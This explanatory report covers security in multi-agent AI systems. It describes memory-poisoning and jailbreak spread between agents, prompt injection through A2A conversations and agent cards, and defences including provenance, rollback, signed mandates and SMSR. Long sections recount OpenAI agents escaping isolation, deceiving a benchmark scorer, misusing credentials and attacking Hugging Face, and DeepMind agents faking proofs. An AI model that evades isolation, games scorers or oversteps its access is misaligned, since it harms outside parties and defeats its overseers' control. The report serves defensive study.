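A note in a shared store has no such threshold, because it stays where every later task can find it. In the earlier example, the original note would mislead agents in 50 tasks even if none of them copied it.

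In the largest demonstration of spread by message, the 2024 Agent Smith experiment, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs (summarised by Lin and colleagues). They showed that a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, could pass from one agent to the next. Pairing means the number of affected agents can at most double in each round, so even a jailbreak that always succeeded would need 20 rounds to spread from one agent to a million.

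Lee and Tiwari's prompt infection, from the same year, also spread by message. Cohen and colleagues, also covered in the survey, built prompts that spread between AI email assistants without anyone clicking anything. Each assistant read the hostile text and sent it to its user's contacts, so c depended on how many contacts the user had.

Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how easy it would be to stop this kind of spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents spread to one another. In one experiment, they gave an agent a passion or belief and then strengthened a pattern in the model's internal activity that they associated with "viral" themes. The agent became substantially more likely to message another agent, which would raise c in the formula. They caution that the pattern may partly reflect direct appeals to spread the idea,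 in which case the themes themselves would matter less.

Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues found this kind of spread easy to prevent for now. He suggests this may be partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would really catch on among agents.

Anderson is more worried about *Thought Virus*, a 2026 study by Weckbecker and colleagues in which misaligned behaviour spreads through subliminal associations. These influence a model without being openly stated in the text. He expects them to be much harder to filter or monitor, although this is his judgement and not a measured result. Both studies can be right, because a filter can search for an idea that agents express in words but has nothing obvious to search for when the influence is hidden.

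Some channels combine both kinds of spread. In July 2026, beliefs spread among OpenAI's agents through a message board, where a post remains available to agents that its author never contacted.

### Limiting and undoing the damage

The simplest way to reduce poisoning is to save less. When an attack presented a false claim as ordinary information, HERMES saved it 65% of the time, while OpenClaw, which has a stricter policy, saved it only 8% of the time. Dash and colleagues point out that saving freely and retrieving memories automatically also make agents better at long tasks, so a stricter policy loses some of the benefit of memory, though they did not measure how much.

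A provenance record lets the software treat notes differently depending on where they came from. It could quarantine any note from an outside web page, keeping it out of ordinary searches until a trusted source confirms it. The café chain could also forbid any payment that relies on a quarantined note.

This works only if agents keep the record of a note's source when they rewrite the note. The note saying that the agent paid the deposit as usual must still list the supplier's web page as its source, or it will look like the company's own experience. Lin and colleagues describe a design by Louck in which a note's authority depends on its original source and on explicit endorsements, so an agent can't increase it by summarising or repeating the note. They also cite a study by Karunanidhi in which penalising untrusted sources improved accuracy but could exclude true information from those sources.

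Provenance also lets a company find and delete copies of a bad note, but deleting everything that might derive from that note can destroy much of the memory. The LinEra system, also in the survey, records every source that was visible when a model wrote a note, and deleting a source makes all the notes that depended on it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the original messages erased 73.0% of the derived notes when the model had summarised whole sessions, and the system's score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model had summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8% of the notes, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A company that wants to be able to clean its agents' memory should therefore have them write each note from a small amount of material.

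Separate memory stores limit how many tasks a bad note can reach. If the café chain divided its 1,000 tasks equally among ten stores, the note would produce five copies instead of 50 and leave the other nine stores clean. But each store would also hold fewer good notes to compete with the bad one, so the chance of retrieval within the affected store would probably rise. The chain would also lose the benefit of sharing what its agents learn. It could recover some of that benefit by moving selected notes to a common store, checking each one first.

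Expiry dates have a similar effect. If notes expire after 100 tasks, the original produces five copies before it disappears, but each copy gets a new expiry date. The bad notes die out only if each one produces fewer than one copy on average, so notes would have to expire in fewer than 20 tasks (20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1), which would be too short for most memories to be useful.

The company could avoid this by giving every copy the expiry date of its oldest source, which again requires provenance. Lin and colleagues warn that choosing which notes to keep by how often agents use them may preserve hostile notes and discard legitimate ones.

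Rollback restores the whole memory to a saved version from before the attack. This removes the false entry and every copy of it without anyone having to find them. However, the company must know when the attack began, and it loses everything useful that its agents have learned since. Rollback may also bring back information that the company has since deleted at a customer's request.

Wang and colleagues use a more selective method that traces which later steps depended on the bad note and redoes only those, but some of the errors came back. Lin and colleagues warn that agents may also carry the bad information in unfinished plans and working summaries, which repairing only the stored notes would miss. No version of rollback recovers money that an agent has already paid to the attacker.

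These measures have had less testing than the filters. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, Gao and colleagues left expiry and access controls to future work, and Dash and colleagues recommend provenance and quarantine but did not test them.

### A defence with a mathematical guarantee

None of the defences so far guarantees a limit on how often an attack can succeed. *SMSR*, a paper by the independent researcher Sharma (2026), offers a method that does. Sharma first argues that no filter can give this guarantee by reading notes alone, because an attacker can always write a false note that reads like a true one. The proof assumes that the filter lets through some fluent text on the right subject, since a filter that blocked everything would be safe but useless.

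The first of SMSR's two parts uses a secret key to attach a code to every note when the memory software writes it, and ignores any note without a valid code. Unlike a digital signature, the code is made and checked with the same key. Sharma tested this part with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 questions about an invented company's policies. Attacks that wrote false policies directly into the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without the codes and never with them.

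However, the codes don't help when the system itself writes the bad note. The café chain's own agent saved the supplier's false account number, so the software would have given the note a valid code. The same is true of the attacks in MPBench and MemoryDojo. When a bad note had a valid code and the codes were the only defense, the attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time.

The second part limits how many answers each of these notes can influence. The software retrieves the 20 most relevant notes and draws five of them at random. The agent answers the question using only those five, and the software repeats the process until it has five answers. A judge, which is also a language model, classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software uses the most common verdict.

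If one of the 20 notes is bad, it has a 5 in 20 chance of being in any given draw. The worst case is that the agent believes it every time. The attacker then wins when the bad note appears in at least three of the five draws, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

A single bad note can succeed at most 10.4% of the time, and in 450 trials it succeeded 8.0% of the time. Sharma also tested a more realistic attack, in which a user got the agent to save the false policy through ordinary conversation. That attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without the defence and 5.3% with it.

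The guarantee weakens as more bad notes are retrieved. With two in 20, the limit rises to 40%, and with three, to 68%. Keeping the limit below 10% takes a pool of about 19 notes for every bad one. Sharma's formula gives a limit of about 9.5% for five bad notes in 95, although the paper says no pool is large enough for five or more. Containing 50 copies would take a pool of roughly 950 notes, nearly all of them honest and relevant to the question. The method therefore works best soon after an attack, before agents have copied the note.

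It also depends on the judge. Comparing exact wording would not be enough, because malicious answers tend to repeat the same false figure while honest ones vary. In one run, the attack won 14 of the 15 questions when the software counted identical answers and two when it counted verdicts. But a company whose judge could reliably recognise malicious answers could reject them without a vote. The judge is most useful if it can recognise when two answers make the same claim, even if it can't determine which claim is true.

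SMSR needs ten model calls for each question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. A simpler method did at least as well against a single bad note. It compares the agent's answer with one the model gives without its memory, and uses the memory-free answer if the two disagree. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against this method, which comes with no guarantee. The method would not suit the café chain, because a model can't give a supplier's account number without looking it up.

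The store in these tests served many users, but only one agent wrote to it. For a team of agents, Sharma suggests that each agent sign its output before another agent's memory accepts it, but leaves that extension to future work.

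## The message board built by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents set up a shared message board without permission, posted their own claims on it and acted on one another's posts for days. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

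OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a flag, a piece of secret data that proves the agent got in. The benchmark's developers estimate that this can't be done for 30% to 40% of the programs, so many agents had impossible tasks. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, got around the isolation and tried to deceive the automated scorer.

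On the evening of 8 July, an agent called PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

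OpenAI's agents had done something similar in June. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how agents with a web-search task left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions.

The July board gave agents very little basis for deciding whether to trust a post. Any agent could post under any name, and nobody rated posts or kept a record of the evidence behind them. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, so alteration was probably a minor problem. The agents had more trouble determining who had written a post, whether it was true, and whether they were allowed to do what it proposed.

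### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. One agent posted the idea, and another later obtained the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the flag produced this way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, any agent could then have submitted its flag and received a perfect score.

The agents had read the research paper about the benchmark and inferred that the scorer would also read each agent's transcript, the record of its work, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. This was a reasonable guess, since their instructions also said that other approaches would fail. But as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI was not running such a check.

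About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. When it asked for notes, PHASEONE10841 sent a file of its findings and told it that the scorer was "strict causal", the agents' term for a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag. PHASEONE10841 presented this as fact, although it was an inference from a paper. The newcomer went on to organise hundreds of agents, mostly in projects to make a cheat look legitimate. Such projects made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face.

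The belief also changed what agents were willing to risk. An agent that had seen its flag without earning it had everything it needed to pass, but it called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to notice and fail it. Other agents recruited poisoned agents for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks, and told one of them that it had no score to lose and could help hundreds of others. One recruit with a very large budget left reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the decision rule for when to act, these agents set the loss L at almost nothing, when they actually stood to lose a perfect score.

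Careful reasoning did not expose the mistake. Just before submitting its work, one agent considered running an experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and it expected a strict judge to reject the result, so it dropped the plan. If it then submitted its flag, it probably passed, and nobody on the board would have found out.

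The belief was hard to correct mainly because each agent could submit only once and stopped running afterwards, so the agents that could have learned the truth could not report it. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had submitted, and one of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt that showed whether an answer had passed.

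Agreement among the agents was weak evidence too, since they had drawn on the same paper and nearly all ran on the same model.

### When agents corrected a false post

Agents did correct some mistakes quickly. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated space on a server. Containers sometimes crashed and restarted, which wiped the agent's recent work. Agents wanted to predict these resets, partly to protect their work and partly because they hoped a reset would help them cheat.

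At first, agents suspected that a shortage of memory was causing the resets. That theory lost support after other agents reported resets while using little memory. Another agent relied on very little data to forecast a wave of resets and told a team to prepare for it. Other agents quickly showed that the forecast was wrong.

A later forecast did more harm. Two large waves of resets came around midnight at the start of 11 July. An agent called ARC23991NEW measured the time between them, assumed the next wave would follow after a similar interval, and persuaded other agents to bring their plans forward. No wave came at the predicted time, so anyone could see that the forecast had failed, but the agents had already hurried an experiment because of it.

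| Claim on the board | How agents could test it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can work out the flag for any task | Compare the result with a real flag | One agent confirmed it |
| A memory shortage causes resets | Compare with other agents' resets | Agents largely abandoned the theory |
| A wave of resets is coming (first forecast) | Wait | Other agents quickly debunked it |
| A wave of resets is coming (later forecast) | Wait | It was wrong, but agents had already changed their plans |
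| The scorer reads transcripts | No direct test before submitting | Agents organised their largest projects around it |

The table suggests that agents corrected a claim when several of them could soon see evidence against it. Nobody had the job of checking posts, so a claim that was hard to test could last as long as it seemed useful. A forecast is easy to test, but the test comes too late for anyone who has to act before the predicted time.

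Several agents accidentally set off signals that looked like news from the scorer, then corrected the mistake themselves by posting apologies and explanations. Another agent, NEWSIG, posted a regular automatic signal so that other agents could tell a reset had happened when the signal stopped. They could then compare their theories about resets with this signal, much as Hearsay-II's programs could compare their guesses with the recording.

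### A coordinator that nobody appointed

The newcomer that had asked for notes became the board's most important early coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. These estimates are uncertain because they compare counts from two different methods.

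Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

Nobody had given this agent authority. It had inherited the founder's notes, had a large budget, and offered organised work to agents that were stuck. None of this showed that its judgement was sound, and its assignments spread the false belief about the scorer. In a designed team, the owner at least knows which agent is in charge.

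The agents' readiness to take orders may have come from their training. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to others. An agent trained this way may not distinguish between an assignment from its real orchestrator and one from a stranger that writes in the same style. Anthropic has found that agents work well when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to deal with long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. OpenAI's agents created a partial hierarchy for themselves.

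The agents also developed rules for shared work. A file could have an owner, and other agents could call for a hold or a veto. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy, but hesitated because the rules allowed only the owner to write to that location. It looked at how agents had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then took their silence as consent.

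One veto did prevent some harm. An agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. However, agents also treated the absence of a veto as permission. One found credentials for an outside company's service and reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to because nobody on the board had prohibited it, even though the other agents had no right to permit it.

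### Why so many agents joined the attack

Agents attacked Hugging Face as part of their search for information about the scorer. They hoped the company's private data would include records of earlier ExploitGym runs. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the method and posted its results, and hundreds of others then left their projects to join the attack.

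The agents had good reason to believe this claim, since a second agent had tested it, but evidence that the method worked did not mean they were allowed to use it. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One continued after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part.

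Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. At least one agent recognised malicious activity and decided to stay out of it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some reported their concerns to the board instead.

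The coordinators' orders explain only part of this. The investigators had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they shared a goal and a belief about how to reach it, not because another agent told them to.

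The false belief about the scorer therefore probably made the attack larger, but agents might have attacked without it. Many of the 89 wanted solutions to their tasks, which would have been useful however the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the events with agents that knew how the scorer worked, because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model.

### Why the agents began to sign their messages

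For most of this period, the agents relied on names that anyone could type. Wijk and colleagues traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that a name usually belonged to one agent. The names were still easy to confuse because agents often built them from task numbers. For example, 23619B, 23619E and 23619F probably all had the same task. A reset could also make an agent forget its own posts, and one agent found messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

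Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Another agent worried that a malicious one could do this on purpose. CDA23, an agent that was coordinating others that day, then posted a public key and announced that any future order to go ahead would need a signature. Within two and a half hours, at least 19 agents had posted keys. By the end of the day, they had sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them signed with CDA23's key.

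The agents used ordinary digital signatures, but each agent issued its own key, and nothing established who held it. Suppose CDA23 posted a key in the morning and a signed order to stop work in the afternoon. A reader could confirm that whoever posted the key had also signed the order, but not that this was the same agent that had used the name CDA23 the day before. If two agents had posted different keys under that name, readers could not have reliably told which was genuine.

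Security engineers call this trust on first use. The reader accepts a key the first time it appears and then checks only that it has not changed. The agents had no root of trust, such as an established issuer of credentials, to vouch for the keys. Their scheme could still prevent a repeat of the morning's accident if readers checked the signatures.

One agent verified the first signed message and two later ones before it agreed to a plan. Another decided to use its key only for important approvals, which saved the work of signing and checking messages where a mistake would do little harm. But a third agent saw a message with what looked like a signature from an agent called FRESHX, considered verifying it, and ran the script without doing so. It then posted that it had acted on signed authorisation. Anyone could have typed an unchecked signature, and here it may have made the agent more confident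 than a plain name would have. Software that hid every message whose signature failed verification could have prevented this.

The signatures came after the attack had mostly ended, so it is unclear whether they would have changed it. They would not have corrected the belief about the scorer, because PHASEONE10841 did write the message that described the scorer as strict, and it appears to have believed it.

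### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The period excludes message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a later group of agents that rediscovered the July board and took up signing. It's therefore unknown whether any agent ever corrected the false belief or whether another agent forged a signature.

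The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

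The investigators probably found nearly all the agents that used the board, because they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their data. The labels for the 100 attackers' motives are less reliable. They depend much more on the model's judgement, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

The agents on the board were also not typical. Anderson argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and that such an agent may have welcomed other agents' behaviour as an excuse. Wijk and colleagues' later findings support him, since the agents that began the search usually had impossible tasks. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the board. The 90% figure therefore describes a largely self-selected group, and the rate among agents with ordinary tasks could be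 much lower.

### Cheating and whistleblowing in a research swarm

A Google DeepMind study provides a comparison, because its agents had permission to communicate. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published in September 2026, followed 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had 71 mathematical problems to solve and instructions not to cheat. They could use a public message board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed an automated checker.

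The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw in the checker that let it pass off a trivial statement as a proof. Other agents found its fake proofs in the library and copied the method. Within about half an hour, the agents had faked proofs of the remaining 34 problems.

The library made the fakes more convincing. Agents went there to study good work, and every proof in it had passed the checker. But the checker confirmed only that a file met the checker's rules, which did not guarantee a real proof of the original problem. The system published the fakes itself, so no agent had to vouch for them.

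Clark reports that nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation, five cheated after first holding back, 24 refused and tried to warn others or defend the rules, and 62 never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that knew about the flaw, 37% cheated. On OpenAI's board, by contrast, more than 90% of the established agents joined the attack.

The two groups differed in too many ways for this to show that Gemini agents are more honest. DeepMind's agents did not have to break any rules to reach the message board, and many had been making honest progress. They also ran on a different model and had a different task. The comparison shows that agents sharing a board don't always follow the first ones to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

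OpenAI's and DeepMind's agents also differed in what they could learn about the scorer. OpenAI's agents never saw the result of a submission, so they kept believing in a check that probably did not exist. DeepMind's agents could see fake proofs entering the library. One of them correctly concluded that the threat to reject cheats was a bluff, and began submitting fake proofs too. This agent behaved worse because it had more accurate information about the scorer.

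The honest agents could correct what others believed but could not undo the cheating. One agent, prover-beta, examined the library and told three others that they couldn't understand the new proofs because the proofs contained no mathematics. It also filed bug reports and stopped proving theorems in protest. Another agent posted a public warning. But nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. Each problem also closed once an agent submitted an accepted answer, so honest agents lost their chance to solve it while they were still working.

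Paglieri and colleagues recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties, and communication channels that humans can inspect. The Next Web points out that agents discovered the cheat through the same channels that spread it, so closing them would have removed the audit. An open channel helps oversight only if someone with the power to act reads it. Nobody with that power was reading in the OpenAI case, and Anderson notes that the company had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for those tests.

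A larger experiment suggests that warnings do have some effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), networks of 256 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Cheating spread between neighbouring agents, and warnings from honest agents reduced it. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet many agents still cheated. A similar reviewer could have kept most of the fake proofs out of DeepMind's library, but some agents would probably have continued to submit them.

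## Signed identities and payment mandates in A2A and AP2

The agents on OpenAI's message board issued their own keys, so a valid signature could not connect a message to any known party. Agents that trade on behalf of different companies need that connection, and two open protocols each provide part of it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), currently at version 1.0.0, lets agents from different organisations find one another and exchange work. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets a user prove what an agent may buy and how much it may pay.

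Suppose the café chain's purchasing manager wants to buy 200 bags of coffee from a new supplier for up to $2,500. She will be on a flight when the two companies' agents settle the price, so her agent has to complete the purchase without her. It will use Agent Cards and mandates. An Agent Card is a file in which an owner lists their agent's name, skills, web address and login methods. A mandate is a signed statement of what a user allows an agent to do.

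| Step | What it proves | To whom | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card | The card came from this web address | Buyer | Usual first step |
| It checks the card's signature | The holder of a certain key approved this exact card | Buyer | No, and the supplier need not sign |
| It logs in and sends the task | The request comes from an account the supplier accepts | Supplier | Yes, by a method the card lists |
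| The supplier signs the order's final terms | The supplier offered these goods at this price | Buyer | Yes, under AP2 |
| The buyer's agent presents a checkout mandate | The user authorised this purchase | Supplier | Yes, under AP2 |
| It presents a payment mandate | The user authorised this payment | Payment companies | Yes, under AP2 |
| The supplier and its payment processor sign receipts | They accepted or rejected the mandates | Buyer and payment companies | Yes, under AP2 |

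These steps deal with origin, alteration and permission. None of them shows that the supplier has 200 bags of good coffee.

### Checking the supplier's card

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how the card is signed and checked. The supplier's software puts the card's fields in a fixed order with fixed spacing, so that two cards with the same content are identical character for character. It signs the result and attaches the signature, the name of the key and the address where others can download the public key. The buyer's software arranges the card the same way, downloads the public key and checks the signature.

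Without this check, anyone who can change the card on its way to the buyer can redirect the buyer's requests to another address or remove a login requirement. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes signing and checking as separate options that are both off by default.

Because signatures are optional, an attacker who alters a card can also delete its signature, and a buyer that accepts unsigned cards would not detect the change. The café chain can prevent this by recording which suppliers sign their cards and rejecting unsigned cards from those suppliers.

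An attacker can also sign the altered card with a new key and give that key's address. The signature is mathematically valid, so the buyer needs its own record of which keys belong to which companies. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide on the website of the software vendor API7, advises companies to decide in advance which issuers they accept, where they get keys and how they handle revoked keys. A2A provides no standard registry of agents, so each company has to build or buy this record. Ghumare stresses that checking the signature is separate from deciding whether to do business with the key's owner.

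Even a genuine card can contain false claims. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* points out that the agent assigning tasks is a language model that chooses between candidates by reading their cards. A rogue agent can win tasks by exaggerating its skills, and its owner can sign the card that contains the exaggeration. A2A describes skills only by names, tags and examples, and doesn't test whether an agent has them. The card's text is also input to the buyer's model, so it can carry a prompt injection. The buyer should therefore treat the text as untrusted even when the signature is valid.

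### Logging in and sending the task

The buyer's agent then logs in, typically with an access token. A2A lets the supplier choose the login method but deprecates some older ones. Lumar's *A2A agent card* gives the example of a method that exposes the user's password. The login identifies the account making the request but doesn't show that the purchasing manager approved this particular order.

The agent can then ask for a quote, which starts a task with its own ID number. Ghumare warns that knowing this number should not be enough to read the task. The supplier's server should also give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else. Otherwise a competitor could try many numbers and learn which ones match existing tasks.

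The supplier's agent can pause a task to ask for further permission if it needs it. The buyer's agent may have to pass that request to the agent or person it works for. Under A2A's rules, pausing the task doesn't itself grant permission, and a credential obtained for one step doesn't automatically cover later ones. Ghumare advises sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent that relays a credential can read it.

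An authenticated agent can still mislead its client. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this over A2A in 2025 with a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news. Before delivering the news, the research assistant used the open conversation to send the financial assistant extra requests. In one test, the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the news summary.

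The researchers built both agents, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. They found no flaw in A2A itself and had seen no real attack of this kind. A signed card would have exposed an impostor, but the research assistant did not need to impersonate anyone. The researchers mainly recommend confirming sensitive actions through a separate channel that the language model can't influence. AP2 does something similar for payments.

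### What the manager signs

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. The manager gives her approval on a "trusted surface", such as a banking app, that no language model may operate. The surface displays the terms and signs them after she confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint.

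Before her flight, she signs two open mandates, which set limits without naming a specific order. The checkout mandate allows her agent to buy 200 bags of a certain coffee from this supplier, and the payment mandate allows it to pay the supplier up to $2,500. Each mandate includes her agent's public key, so another agent that copies the mandates can't use them without her agent's private key.

The agents then settle on $12 a bag. The supplier signs the final terms, with a total of $2,400. The buyer's agent creates two closed mandates, which apply only to this order, and signs them with its own key. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed terms, a short code computed from their text. If anyone changed the terms, the hash would change too, which prevents an attacker from attaching the manager's payment to a different order. If the manager had been available, she could have signed the closed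 mandates herself.

The supplier checks the signatures on the checkout mandates, compares the hash with its own copy of the terms, and tests the order against the manager's limits. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, does the equivalent for the payment mandates before it releases a payment token. The supplier's payment processor then confirms that the token covers this order. Conventional software must do all these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of a company's communication. If a verifier doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the order as breaking that limit, and can then ask for the manager's direct approval.

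The two sides also have to read each limit the same way, as in Reid and colleagues' example of 18 bags and 18 crates. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, and its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. The manager's $2,500 limit should be written as 250000 in the payment mandate. A verifier that read this number as dollars would allow payments of up to $250,000, and every signature would still be valid.

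If the parties later disagree, the mandates and receipts show what the manager authorised and which terms the supplier signed. They don't show whether the coffee arrived or matched its description. AP2 leaves the process for settling disputes to others.

A deceived agent can also make a bad purchase within its limits. If the coffee is worth $10 a bag, a hostile web page could lead the agent to pay $12.50, and the chain would lose $500 on an authorised order.

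### Passing on part of a spending limit

AP2 v0.2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope, although its designers consider it possible. Its rule for checking mandates suggests how such delegation could work.

Suppose a user grants an agent $100. The agent hires a second agent to find coffee filters and passes on $40 of that limit. The second agent finds filters for $35 and presents this chain:

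| Document | Key that signed it | Key it authorises | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's mandate | User's | First agent's | Up to $100 |
| First agent's mandate | First agent's | Second agent's | Up to $40 |
| Purchase | Second agent's | None | $35 |

The verifier first checks that each signature after the user's comes from the key that the previous document authorised. It then checks that no link widens the grant. If L₁ to Lₙ are the successive limits and x is the price, the condition is

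L₁ ≥ L₂ ≥ … ≥ Lₙ ≥ x.

Here, 100 ≥ 40 ≥ 35, so the purchase passes. If the second agent changes its limit from $40 to $90, the first agent's signature no longer matches the text. The second agent could instead write a new mandate that gives a third agent $90. Its signature would be valid, but the verifier would reject the mandate because $90 is more than the second agent's $40 limit.

AP2 instead has the verifier test the final purchase against the limits in every open mandate, so the most anyone can spend is the smallest limit in the chain. With limits of $100, $40 and $90, a $60 purchase fails but a $35 purchase passes. The stricter rule would also reject the $35 purchase, which could block a legitimate order but would reveal that an agent with a $40 limit had tried to grant $90.

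Other limits work the same way. An agent with permission to buy from three shops can pass on permission for one of them but can't add a fourth, and a later mandate can't outlast an earlier one.

Checking each chain separately doesn't limit the agents' total spending. If the user sets a $100 limit and the first agent lets each of three agents spend $40, all three chains pass, but together the agents can spend $120. Preventing this requires someone to keep a running total. AP2's budget limit for repeated payments requires one, but a payment company can enforce the limit only if it knows about every payment. If the three agents use three payment companies that don't share records, each company sees only a valid $40 purchase.

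A single agent can also try to use one open mandate for two orders. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but the specification doesn't require them to. Compliance therefore depends on the buyer's own software. AP2 suggests having conventional code control the agent's key, so that a manipulated language model can't sign the second order, but this wouldn't stop a thief who has copied the key.

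### Who vouches for the manager

The supplier has never dealt with the purchasing manager, so it needs a reason to accept her signature. AP2 offers two models.

In the first, the manager has a credential from an issuer that the supplier and the payment companies already trust. For example, her bank confirms who she is and signs a statement linking the key on her phone to her payment card. A verifier checks the bank's signature on the credential and then the manager's signature on the mandate. She can use one credential to authorise many agents, and the verifier doesn't need to know any of them.

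In the second, verifiers trust the company that provides the agent. That company gets the manager's consent on its own trusted surface and signs the mandate for her. Nobody has to issue a credential beforehand, but every verifier has to decide which agent companies to trust. The company also controls both the agent and the screen where the manager approves the agent's actions, so a dishonest or careless company could undermine both.

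Credentials for agents lack widely trusted issuers. The first model partly avoids this problem because its credential identifies a person, and banks already check people's identities. AP2 aims to limit agents' behaviour whether or not they are trustworthy. A supplier that also wants to know whose agent it is dealing with needs another protocol.

Sometimes an issuer must revoke a credential (cancel it before it expires), for example because the manager has lost her phone or left the company. Revocation works only when verifiers learn about it. They can ask the issuer at every purchase, but then the issuer learns where the manager shops, and purchases stop if its server fails. Or they can download a list of revoked credentials at intervals, but the list goes out of date between downloads. If the café chain reports a theft three hours after it happens and the supplier downloads the list once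 a day, the thief could use the credential for up to 27 hours.

Short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task requires. In its worked examples, mandates last one hour, while a user's credential lasts more than six years, so revocation matters much more for the credential. But some tasks need a long mandate, such as AP2's example of an agent that waits to buy shoes until the price drops below $100, which could take months.

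Under AP2, the shopping agent should give the manager a way to manage her active mandates in case she changes her mind during that time. This is little help if the agent is hostile. A payment company can cancel tokens it has issued, but AP2 v0.2 does not define a standard way for a user to tell every verifier that a mandate no longer applies.

### Stolen keys and careless issuers

The damage from a stolen key depends on what others accept it for.

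| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What limits the damage |
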